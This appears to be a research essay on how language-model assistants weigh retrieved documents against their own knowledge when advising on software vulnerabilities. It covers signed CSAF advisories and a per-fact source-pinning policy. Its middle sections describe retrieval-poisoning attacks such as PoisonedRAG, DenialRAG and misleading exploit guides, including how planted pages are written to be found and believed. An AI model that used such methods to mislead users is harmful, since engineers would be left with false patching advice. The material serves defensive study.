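| The source is wrong and the model is right | A write-up claims that Java's own protections block Log4Shell | Reject the source |
| The model knows nothing about the flaw | On the day of React2Shell's disclosure, a write-up claims that Next.js already blocks the attack | Look for more evidence, or admit the uncertainty |

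A model that always followed its sources would get the curl score right and Log4Shell wrong, and one that never followed them would do the opposite. Because the second model would score very well in any experiment that used only false documents, a fair test also needs correct documents that contradict the model's training.

### Small errors and unsure models

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) was an early test of both kinds. The researchers asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered first from memory, then with a document that contained either the correct answer or an altered one. To alter the answers, the researchers multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with anything from a similar real name to a joke.

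GPT-4o and the 2024 version of Claude Opus were much more likely to accept an error from a document than to refuse a correction. When the model had been right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the document was right and the model had been wrong, both accepted the correction in about 90% of cases and kept their own answer in only 4%. In the remaining cases, they gave an answer that matched neither.

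Models were more likely to accept small errors than large ones. GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine was 20 mg, instead of the correct 30 mg. It accepted 45 mg from an altered document but kept its own answer when the document gave 300 mg. This matters for vulnerability records because a wrong version number rarely looks absurd. The altered Buildah record, for example, changes only one digit of the fixed version.

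Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability a model assigned to the words of its first answer. For every ten-point rise in that probability, the chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Even a nearly certain model could therefore follow the document quite often.

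### Planted documents

An attacker who wants to mislead a model must get a false page retrieved and make it convincing. In Zou, Geng and colleagues' *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the planted text opens with the user's likely question, so that a search ranks it highly, and continues with a short passage, written by GPT-4, that supports the false answer. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or to the rest of the database.

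The researchers added five such texts per question to a database of about 2.7 million. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, then gave the attacker's answer to 97 of 100 questions. Without the planted texts, it had answered 70% correctly.

The 97% success rate depends heavily on the number of texts retrieved. The system gave the model the five best matches, and nearly all of them were the attacker's. When the researchers retrieved more than five, the model also saw genuine texts and the attack succeeded less often. Success also fell to 69% when the planted texts did not open with the question, because the search then found fewer of them. A CVE number in the name of a fake exploit repository can likewise help a search find it.

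Later attacks need fewer pages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows the attacker only one planted text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes a single page that names the correct answer and then gives a reason to reject it. The attack is meant for models that would otherwise answer correctly, since newer and stronger models may be better at resisting a page that merely asserts a wrong answer. A page about Buildah could say that early reports gave the fixed version as 1.25.0 and that the maintainers later corrected this to 1.24.0. Maintainers do publish corrections like that, so an assistant would have trouble rejecting the page on its wording alone.

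### Models from 2026

Newer models still tend to repeat what they have just read. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 trivia questions, each preceded by one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

These rates don't show that models have become more likely to accept false information since GPT-4o's 61%. Wu and colleagues' figure covers only questions that the model had answered correctly from memory, whereas many of Jeripity Venkata's questions concern films so obscure that the models may never have learned the answer. A prompt consisting of a statement and a question can also look like a reading exercise, where the correct answer is to repeat the statement. Still, for the best-known third of the subjects, four of the five models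 followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time.

The models accepted the false sentence less often when they had answered before seeing it. In that case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Llama 4 Maverick accepted it for 85% of the least-known subjects but 54% of the best-known ones.

The wording of the task had a larger effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Telling an assistant to answer only from retrieved records is a sensible way to stop it inventing details, but it also means telling it to repeat any errors in those records.

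### Experiments with CVEs

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) wrote a misleading guide to each of 11 real CVEs and gave the guides to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each guide described an invented obstacle to the attack, such as a safety check. The researchers counted a guide as successful if the agent's plan depended on a claim that appeared only in that guide.

The agent rejected the guides to all three well-documented flaws, including Log4Shell. It accepted the guides to seven of the eight flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. One of these was the guide to React2Shell, which claimed that a Next.js check against forged requests was an obstacle to the attack. The exception was the guide to a flaw in the Redis database, which an earlier model had accepted. Opus 4.6 had enough information about how Redis isolates scripts to reject it.

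Park and colleagues attribute the pattern to the evidence an agent has against a claim. It can reject a false claim that contradicts code it can see, and sometimes one that contradicts its training. If it has neither kind of evidence, it tends to believe the claim. That explanation is plausible, but for the CVEs it is partly circular, because the researchers sorted the claims into these groups partly by whether the agent had believed them. Eleven CVEs are also a small sample, and each guide made a different false claim, so some claims may have been more convincing than others.

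The React2Shell result applies best to the first hours after disclosure. An assistant that searches today would probably find the vendor's advisory and working exploits alongside a false guide, and a model trained since then may know the flaw well. Even without those sources, the agents could have inspected the exact version of the software or tested how it behaved when running, but none of them tried to do either.

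In *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025) tested a different error, in which the search returns the wrong vulnerability. They asked three fairly small open models about 500 CVEs and sometimes gave them the description of another CVE whose number ended in the same digits. ChatGPT's web search had made similar mistakes when they asked it about nonexistent CVE numbers.

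Retrieval can correct a model's error about a vulnerability or introduce a new one. Without any retrieved text, Google's Gemma 3 27B described CVE-2024-5756, a flaw in an email plugin for WordPress, as a flaw in VMware's ESXi server software. With the correct record, it described the flaw accurately. With the wrong record, it followed that record too and confidently described a flaw in a different WordPress plugin.

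Across all 500 CVEs, the models relied on the wrong descriptions about as much as on the right ones. The researchers estimated this reliance from the models' internal representations of words before the models had done much processing, so the estimate is probably close to a count of the words that the answer shares with the retrieved text. It doesn't measure how many answers were wrong.

A model's memory of a CVE number is a poor check on a source. In Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues' *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (2025), ChatGPT wrote plausible advisories for 97 of 100 made-up CVE numbers. It flagged none of them when asked directly whether they were fake. For 100 real numbers, 95 of its descriptions were totally different from the real advisory. When such a model's output contradicts an official record, that is very weak evidence that the record is wrong.

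Other experiments concern correct records that the model hasn't learned. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tug-of-War within A Decade*, asked models about high-severity CVE records that had changed. Without retrieval, the models scored between 0.24 and 0.36 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. A basic retrieval system scored 0.28, because it almost never found the right record among others with similar numbers and wording. Better retrieval raised the score to 0.83 with the same model, GPT-4o-mini. (The paper's introduction swaps its correctness scores with those for another measure, so an assistant that summarised it could easily report the wrong ones.)

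*Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) found a similar pattern with true-or-false statements about new vulnerabilities. Accuracy was 59.2% without retrieval, 57.6% with basic retrieval and 82.8% with text the researchers selected and formatted by hand. Even after retrieving three documents, the model rejected a correct statement that CVE-2024-5022 affects Firefox for iOS before version 126. The researchers attribute this to untidy formatting and differences in terminology, so when a model rejects a correction, it doesn't always mean that it gave more weight to its training.

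None of these experiments changed only a severity score, an affected range or a fixed version in an otherwise correct record. The general results suggest that models would often accept such a change, since it is small and a model rarely has high confidence in the true value. The percentages don't apply to vulnerability records, because a drug dose or a film director is a very different kind of fact from a package version, and an assistant may have an official record as well as the altered one.

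### Five copies of one page

An assistant that compares several pages can still go wrong by counting copies as separate evidence. Suppose it starts with a 30% probability for the false claim that Buildah 1.24.0 contains the fix, then finds a page that supports the claim. Assume that such a page is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each independent page multiplies the odds by 3.

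```
Starting odds:            0.30 / 0.70 = 3/7

One page:                 3/7 × 3 = 9/7
                          probability = 9 / (9 + 7) = 56%

Five independent pages:   3/7 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 729/7
                          probability = 729 / (729 + 7) = 99%

Five copies of one page:  3/7 × 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 9/7
                          probability = 56%
```

A copied page doesn't change the odds that the claim is true, because a site that republishes without checking would do so either way. If one of the sites had tested version 1.24.0 itself, its page would be stronger evidence. Two independent pages would raise the probability to 79%.

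Counting copies as independent pages can even lead an assistant to override an official source. Suppose the project's own advisory contradicts the claim, and is 20 times as likely to do so if the claim is false as if it is true. The probability that the claim is true falls to 6% if the assistant counts the five copies as one source. An assistant that counts them as five independent pages would put it at 84% and tell the engineer that version 1.24.0 is safe.

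Language models don't normally do this calculation, but the number of texts making a claim seems to influence them. Zou and colleagues' attack worked better as the number of planted texts per question rose from one to five, even though all of them came from the same attacker. Some of that improvement came from pushing genuine texts out of the results, so it doesn't show how much repetition alone influences a model. An assistant can avoid counting one source several times by grouping pages according to where their information came from.

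### What the remedies gain and lose

Several remedies reduce the number of false claims models accept, but fewer experiments also measure how often a remedy makes a model keep a wrong answer when the document is correct.

| Remedy and model | Followed a false document | Kept a wrong answer despite a correct document |
|---|---|---|
| Five documents instead of one, GPT-4o | 58% → 38% | 4% → 4% |
| Five documents instead of one, Claude Opus (2024) | 29% → 24% | 4% → 7% |
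| Comparing the model's confidence with and without the document, GPT-4o | 61% → 21% | 4% → 17% |
| Answering before reading, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% → 85% | No measurement |
| Separating claims the agent can check from those it can't, Park and colleagues' agent | 100% → about 0% | No measurement |

Reading four extra documents helped GPT-4o and did it little harm. For the 2024 Claude Opus, it probably did more harm than good. Opus followed false documents 5 percentage points less often, but it followed correct ones only 78% of the time, down from 90%, mostly because more of its answers matched neither the document nor its memory. Wu and colleagues had chosen the extra documents for their similarity to the question, so they didn't necessarily contain the answer.

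Comparing sources directly works better when one of them is reliable. Park and colleagues report that the agent's belief in false guides dropped substantially when it could also retrieve correct ones. Searching for more sources didn't solve the problem when no correct document was available.

The order of the pages can also affect the comparison. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 5,781 examples with conflicting evidence and found a consistent bias towards the evidence that came first. Adjusting the models' internal activity improved their accuracy, but a company that uses a model through an online service usually can't do that. It could instead ask the same question twice, reversing the order of the pages the second time. If the answer changes, the assistant shouldn't present either version as settled.

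Asking a model for its own answer before it reads a source lets it compare the two. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) tries a variation in which the model can already see the document, and acknowledges that the model's answer then isn't purely from memory. Either version could backfire with CVE numbers. Gemma, for example, would have committed to a flaw in VMware before reading the correct record about WordPress.

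Committing a model to its first answer could be especially harmful when the facts have changed. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote address, reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Severity scores and affected version ranges are often both revised and disputed. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but mostly used stable facts, such as who directed a film.

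Park and colleagues' instruction to separate checkable claims from uncheckable ones had the largest effect. In five hacking exercises, the agent went from believing every false claim to believing almost none. However, the exercises came with source code the agent could fall back on, and every claim in the test was false. An agent that ignored everything it couldn't check would have scored just as well, but it would also have ignored a correct warning about a new vulnerability.

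The confidence method has the clearest measurements of both effects. It compares how probable the model finds its answer with and without the document, adjusts for the fact that documents generally raise confidence, and keeps the answer that scores higher. GPT-4o then followed false documents much less often, but it kept a wrong answer in 17% of the cases where the document was correct. For Llama-3, that rate rose from 4% to 38%. (Wu and colleagues' table gives half of each of these figures, evidently because it averages over two equal groups of questions.)

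If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, GPT-4o's figures imply that the method helps only when the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of conflicts. A stranger's README could easily be that unreliable. The method would probably do more harm than good when an official record disagrees with a model's memory of a CVE number.

Zhou and colleagues trained two small models on old and new versions of CVE records so that they would prefer the new one. With the improved retrieval system, these models scored 0.83 and 0.88 for correctness, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini without the training, so most of the improvement came from finding the right record. A model trained to prefer updates might also prefer a false update. Labels showing a page's date and origin seem likely to help with outdated scores, but the experiment doesn't show whether a visible date would help a model choose between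 two records.

Origin labels need to come from the software that retrieves the page, since an attacker can write "official advisory" at the top of any page. *DenialRAG* notes that models often follow coherent text that is presented as authoritative. Park and colleagues also expect attackers to imitate the style of vendors' advisories, though they didn't test this.

A model can also decline to answer, which would prevent many errors, but a high refusal rate can look better than it is. In the true-or-false test of new vulnerabilities, the model scored 59.2% without retrieval by answering "false" every time, and so rejected every correct statement. An evaluation of abstention should therefore count correct updates the model rejected separately from false claims it avoided.

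Park and colleagues recommend that when a plan depends mainly on a claim an agent can't verify, the agent treat the plan as provisional and look for more evidence or ask a person. The agent can still give advice in the meantime. For example, an assistant that reads the false React2Shell guide could tell an engineer that it can't confirm that Next.js blocks the attack, and recommend installing the update without waiting for confirmation.

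## Signed advisories and rules for choosing between sources

A vendor's digital signature is much harder to forge than the words "official advisory" at the top of a page. Some vendors publish signed advisories in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) format, so software can check where an advisory came from before a model reads it. A signed advisory can still contain mistakes, so an assistant also needs a rule for which publisher to believe about which fact.

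### One advisory, part by part

Red Hat's *RHSA-2023:5309* (2023) is a CSAF advisory for the libwebp flaw in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8. It is a JSON file, which stores information in named fields.

| Part of the file | Content |
|---|---|
| Publisher | Red Hat Product Security, in the category "vendor" |
| Product tree | Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 and 31 package files that belong to it |
| Product status | All 31 files "fixed", at version 1.0.0-8.el8_8.1 |
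| Remedy | Install the update; no workaround |
| Exploitation | A link to CISA's list, dated 13 September 2023 |
| Document status | "Final", version 3 |
| Revision history | Two entries with the same time on 20 September 2023, and one on 18 March 2026 |

The product tree gives each package an identifier, which the rest of the file uses to show which packages are fixed and how to update them. Software can match these identifiers exactly to avoid comparing a Red Hat package with a Debian one.

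The file doesn't list affected versions, so a reader has to infer that earlier builds of the same package are vulnerable. The same long list of identifiers appears under "fixed", the remedies and the scores. A list of affected packages would look much the same apart from its heading, and retrieval software that split the file into passages could separate the two. It is safer to have ordinary code read the file and give the model a short result, such as "libwebp on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8: fixed in 1.0.0-8.el8_8.1".

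The revision history leaves out at least one change, the addition of the rejected duplicate CVE-2023-5129, which Google published five days after the advisory. Red Hat's *Important* (2023), the email that announced the advisory, named only CVE-2023-4863. The 2026 entry reads "Last generated version", which suggests that software rebuilt the file, so an assistant shouldn't present that date as a change in Red Hat's advice.

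An advisory marked "final" can still change. In *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2026), a draft standard from OASIS, editing software suggests the status "interim" for advisories that change often and, by default, "final" after six weeks without a new release.

The file also lists a severity score of 9.6 for CVE-2023-4863 and 0.0 for its duplicate, CVE-2023-5129. An assistant asked about the duplicate could quote a severity of zero from the vendor's own advisory.

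### Finding the key and checking the file

A program that fetches advisories starts from the vendor's own domain. DefectDojo, a tool for tracking vulnerabilities, directs users to `provider-metadata.json` in `/.well-known/csaf/`. According to Greenbone's *Understanding CSAF 2.0 Stakeholders and Roles*, this file identifies the publisher and links to its public key. Red Hat's *CSAF VEX documents now generally available* describes two small files that the company also publishes with each advisory, one containing a hash (a short string computed from the advisory's contents) and the other containing the signature.

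The client can then check an advisory in four steps:

1. Download the public key and compare its fingerprint with the one in the metadata.
2. Download the advisory, its hash and its signature from the location that the metadata gives.
3. Compute the advisory's hash and compare it with the published one.
4. Use the public key to check the signature against the advisory.

A matching hash shows that the download isn't damaged, but an attacker who altered the advisory could also publish a new hash. A valid signature requires the vendor's private key, but on a first visit the client gets the public key from the same site as the advisory, so someone who controlled the site could replace both. A client that saves the key's fingerprint will notice if the key changes later.

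The client also has to start from the right domain. The attackers behind the fake WordPress patch could have signed an advisory with their own key and published that key on their imitation site, and every check would have passed for a client that started there.

The signature covers only the exact file the vendor signed. GCVE displays the contents of Red Hat's advisory without the signature, so a client should use the link in that copy to fetch the original. OSV (2024) converts the advisory into its own format and gives a publication date of 16 September 2024, almost a year after the real one. An assistant that sorted results by date could mistake this copy for a new advisory. Under the draft CSAF standard, a program that changes an advisory must give it a new identifier and link to the original, but that rule doesn't apply to conversions into other formats.

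### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents are true. The CNA's impossible libwebp range would have been just as wrong with a signature. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) describes the same limit in US guidance on lists of software components. The guidance adds a signature field so that recipients can confirm a list is genuine, but fully verifying the list's accuracy is beyond the guidance's scope.

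A signature also does not prove that an advisory is complete. Red Hat's file covers one package on one system and gives no information about the copy of libwebp inside an Electron program on the same computer.

A signature can also remain valid after the vendor changes the advice. Red Hat signed its September 2023 email, so an attacker who wanted to hide a later correction could send a client the old email, and it would still pass the signature check. The client should compare an advisory's version number with the latest one the vendor lists.

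Advice that is still correct about one flaw can recommend a version that is vulnerable to others. AhnLab's *React Server Component Security Update Advisory* lists all three React versions that fixed React2Shell as affected by later flaws that can make a server unavailable. An assistant should therefore check a version for other known flaws before recommending it.

A signed advisory can still contain text that a model mistakes for an instruction, for example if an attacker has broken into the vendor's publishing system. The assistant should treat the text as information about a vulnerability, whoever signed it.

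### The standard and its publishers

The approved version of the standard is apparently still CSAF 2.0, which OASIS adopted in November 2022. OASIS (2025) announced that it had also become an international standard, ISO/IEC 20153. OASIS put a draft of version 2.1 out for public review in 2026. The draft has separate document types for withdrawn and superseded advisories, which would make outdated ones easier for an assistant to recognise.

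The Linux companies Red Hat and SUSE publish CSAF files for their products. CISA publishes them for industrial control systems and medical devices, which helps with products whose makers don't publish their own. Many suppliers are still not covered, and most of the advisories discussed earlier were ordinary web pages or entries in other formats.

### Statements that a product is not affected

A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document states whether a vulnerability affects a particular product. In CSAF, a supplier can mark a product as fixed, affected, not affected or under investigation.

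Red Hat gives the example of CVE-2023-0296, a flaw in its OpenShift platform, which consists of many container images. Only one image contained the vulnerable component. Red Hat marked that image as fixed and the others as not affected, with the reason `component_not_present`. A scanner that checked only the OpenShift version might have flagged every image.

An assistant could use such statements to avoid recommending pointless updates. For React2Shell, Red Hat lists the state of each product, including "Not affected" for its streams for Apache Kafka. SolarWinds' *React Server Components and Next.js vulnerability* states in prose that the company's products don't use the affected package versions, but software can't easily match that statement to a particular product and version. More suppliers are moving to the machine-readable form, including Microsoft, which announced an expansion of its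 VEX data in *Toward greater transparency* (2026).

A false "not affected" statement is dangerous because the engineer will probably do nothing. The reason given with the statement can help an agent check it. For example, if the reason is `component_not_present`, the agent can list the packages in the image.

VEX files can also preserve confusion about CVE numbers. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, displays a Red Hat VEX file for the rejected CVE-2023-5129. The file marks 502 entries as fixed and seven as affected, but rates the overall severity as "None". SUSE's file for the same number rates it as "important". An assistant that ignored files rated "None" would miss the seven affected entries.

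Software that imports advisories can add its own information. DefectDojo assigns "Medium" to an advisory that has no severity score, because a lower level might hide the advisory from users. This default is sensible, but an assistant that reads DefectDojo's data could present "Medium" as the vendor's judgment.

### Who wrote each part of a CVE record

CVE records have a similar problem, since several organisations can add to them. The CNA's text is in one section, and later additions are in separate sections marked "adp", for authorized data publisher. For example, in CIRCL's copy of the React2Shell record, exploitation is listed as "active" in an "adp" section.

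Retrieval software often converts such a record to plain text, which removes these boundaries. In the curl record, the list of affected products that Siemens added would then follow MITRE's description with no sign that a different organisation wrote it. An assistant could tell an engineer that MITRE had found the flaw in Siemens controllers. The software should instead label each passage with its author, date and section.

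The label also helps when sources give different dates. CIRCL's page on React2Shell includes an entry from a European list of exploited vulnerabilities, with a report date of 8 April 2026. CISA had listed the vulnerability four months earlier. Without the label, an assistant might conclude that attacks began in April.

### A source for each fact

Source pinning is a rule that a given fact may come only from named sources. The sources are chosen separately for each kind of fact, rather than from a single ranking of websites, because a source can be reliable about one fact and useless about another. For instance, CISA's list is good evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw, but the engineer has to go to the vendor to find out which package fixes it.

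| Fact | Pinned source | If the source gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a CVE exists and is reserved, published, disputed or rejected | The CVE record | Report that there is no valid record, and don't guess which product it concerns |
| The fixed version | The vendor, project or distributor that built the installed copy | Use GitHub's reviewed advisory or OSV, and tell the engineer it is a substitute |
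| Whether attackers have exploited the flaw | CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities | Answer "not listed", never "not exploited" |
| Whether an exploit works | None; public PoCs are unverified leads | Don't run the code outside an isolated test, and don't treat its failure as evidence of safety |

The policy doesn't require a particular source for severity scores, because they depend heavily on who assigned them and for what product. An assistant should name the scorer whenever it gives a score. Under the draft CSAF standard, programs that display advisories are to prefer the advisory author's own score. This makes sense for that author's products, but it makes less sense for another company's program that contains the affected library.

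A pinned source can also be late. On the day a flaw becomes public, the vendor may have released an update before CISA has listed the flaw or anyone has published a working exploit. The assistant should recommend the update without waiting for either. If there is no update yet, it can suggest restricting access to the affected service, and it should give the time of its last check so the engineer knows when to look again.

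When sources contradict each other, the assistant should report both claims and who made each one. The engineer may not have to decide who is right. If the update is routine and takes little effort, installing it at the next opportunity may be sensible even when the evidence for the flaw is doubtful, but an emergency shutdown needs better evidence.

### The policy on four cases

The outcomes below are inferred from the documented facts of each case. They are not results from testing an assistant.

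| Case | Where the policy helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| curl, CVE-2020-19909 | The assistant finds the dispute and ignores copies of the withdrawn 9.8 score | MITRE and curl still disagree about whether the bug is a vulnerability |
| libwebp, CVE-2023-4863 | Debian and Red Hat users get the right package version for their system | An assistant that consults only Debian misses the copy of libwebp inside an Electron program |
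| WordPress, CVE-2023-45124 | Neither the CVE record nor WordPress's site supports the fake patch, so the assistant doesn't recommend it | Someone who has already installed it gets no help, because the warnings came from security companies |
| React2Shell, CVE-2025-55182 | The assistant recommends React's fixed versions and ignores the failed exploits | CISA's listing came about 41 hours after the first scans |

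For libwebp, the policy works only if the assistant knows who built the installed copy. If the engineer's own company wrote the chat program, there may be no outside advisory for it. The assistant would have to identify the program's Electron version and use the Electron advisory.

In the WordPress case, the reserved CVE record alone would have given an assistant little reason to reject the fake patch. The policy helps because it also sends the assistant to WordPress's own site.

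The policy would also need an exception for incidents. An engineer deciding whether to install something needs the vendor's site, but one who has already installed it needs Wordfence's or Sucuri's analysis. Without the exception, the assistant would give that engineer a rejected CVE record and no instructions for finding the back door.

CISA's delay in listing React2Shell would do little harm if the assistant recommended the update anyway. The delay would matter more to a company that patches only when CISA lists a flaw. GCVE's copy of the listing also includes CISA's note that the rejected second number, CVE-2025-66478, is associated with CVE-2025-55182, so an assistant that searched the text for the rejected number would find the right record.

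The policy is most useful for deciding how to patch. It gives little help with detection rules, because the pinned sources don't have to describe what an attack looks like. For Cisco ISE, the useful description came from Gould, an independent researcher. An assistant writing a detection rule has to read such research and label it as unofficial until someone has tested the attack against vulnerable software.

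### Objections to relying on official sources

Vendors have an interest in making their flaws look minor. The policy reduces this problem by taking only the fixed version number from the vendor, not the severity or the evidence of exploitation. A vendor has much less reason to give a false version number, because customers who updated to that version would still be vulnerable.

Signed advisories don't help if a vendor fixes a flaw without announcing it, because there is then no advisory to retrieve and perhaps no CVE record. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that CISA and four allied agencies have told suppliers to avoid silent fixes, assign CVE numbers to flaws they find themselves, and publish CSAF advisories without a paywall. But this is advice, and a vendor that wants to hide a flaw is the least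 likely to follow it.

Small projects may publish no advisories, in which case the assistant can use the project's release notes or the source code change that fixed the flaw. These are weaker evidence of origin than a signature, but often better evidence about the fix than a blog post. Accepting only signed files would exclude much of the open-source software that companies use, so a signature should count in an advisory's favor but not be required.

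Independent researchers pose a harder problem because they are sometimes right before the official sources are, or when those sources are wrong. The CVE Program lets some of them publish official records. AISLE (2026), a company that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, announced in August that it could assign CVE numbers to flaws it discovers in other people's software. It can do so only when no other CNA covers that software more specifically, so it couldn't use this status to overrule curl, for example, which is its own CNA.

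The policy therefore shouldn't stop an assistant from reading independent research. Davidson's warning that early React2Shell exploits were fake was correct and urgent, and an assistant should have passed it on and attributed it to him. The policy only prevents the assistant from presenting an unofficial claim as settled or silently substituting it for the fixed version a vendor lists. This will sometimes delay a correct answer, but it keeps a stranger's README from changing the patching advice.

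### Tests of assistants that use official sources

Researchers have built several assistants around official data, but apparently nobody has tested a policy like this one. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes *ProveRAG*, which retrieves and summarises text from the NVD, the CWE catalogue of software weaknesses, and the pages they link to. It records the source of each piece of information, which makes checking easier, and has the model criticise its own answers. But NVD entries can link to unvetted exploits, so an assistant that follows those links isn't limited to official material.

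Fayyazi and colleagues describe ChatNVD, which writes short summaries of vulnerabilities from NVD data. It would avoid false claims in exploit repositories but repeat the NVD's errors and omissions, such as the missing package version for Debian's libwebp.

The best measurements come from Zhou and colleagues, whose system used official CVE data but did badly until its search could find the right record. Restricting an assistant to official data therefore isn't enough. The experiment doesn't show how much safer official data is than the open web, because every version of the system that retrieved anything used official records.

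Researchers could run a fairly simple direct comparison by giving the same questions to one assistant that follows the policy and another that searches freely, then counting the false claims each accepts and the correct warnings each misses. The test should include the WordPress case twice, once for an administrator who has just received the email and once for one who has already installed the plugin. The policy should help the first administrator, but the second would probably get better advice from the assistant that searches freely.
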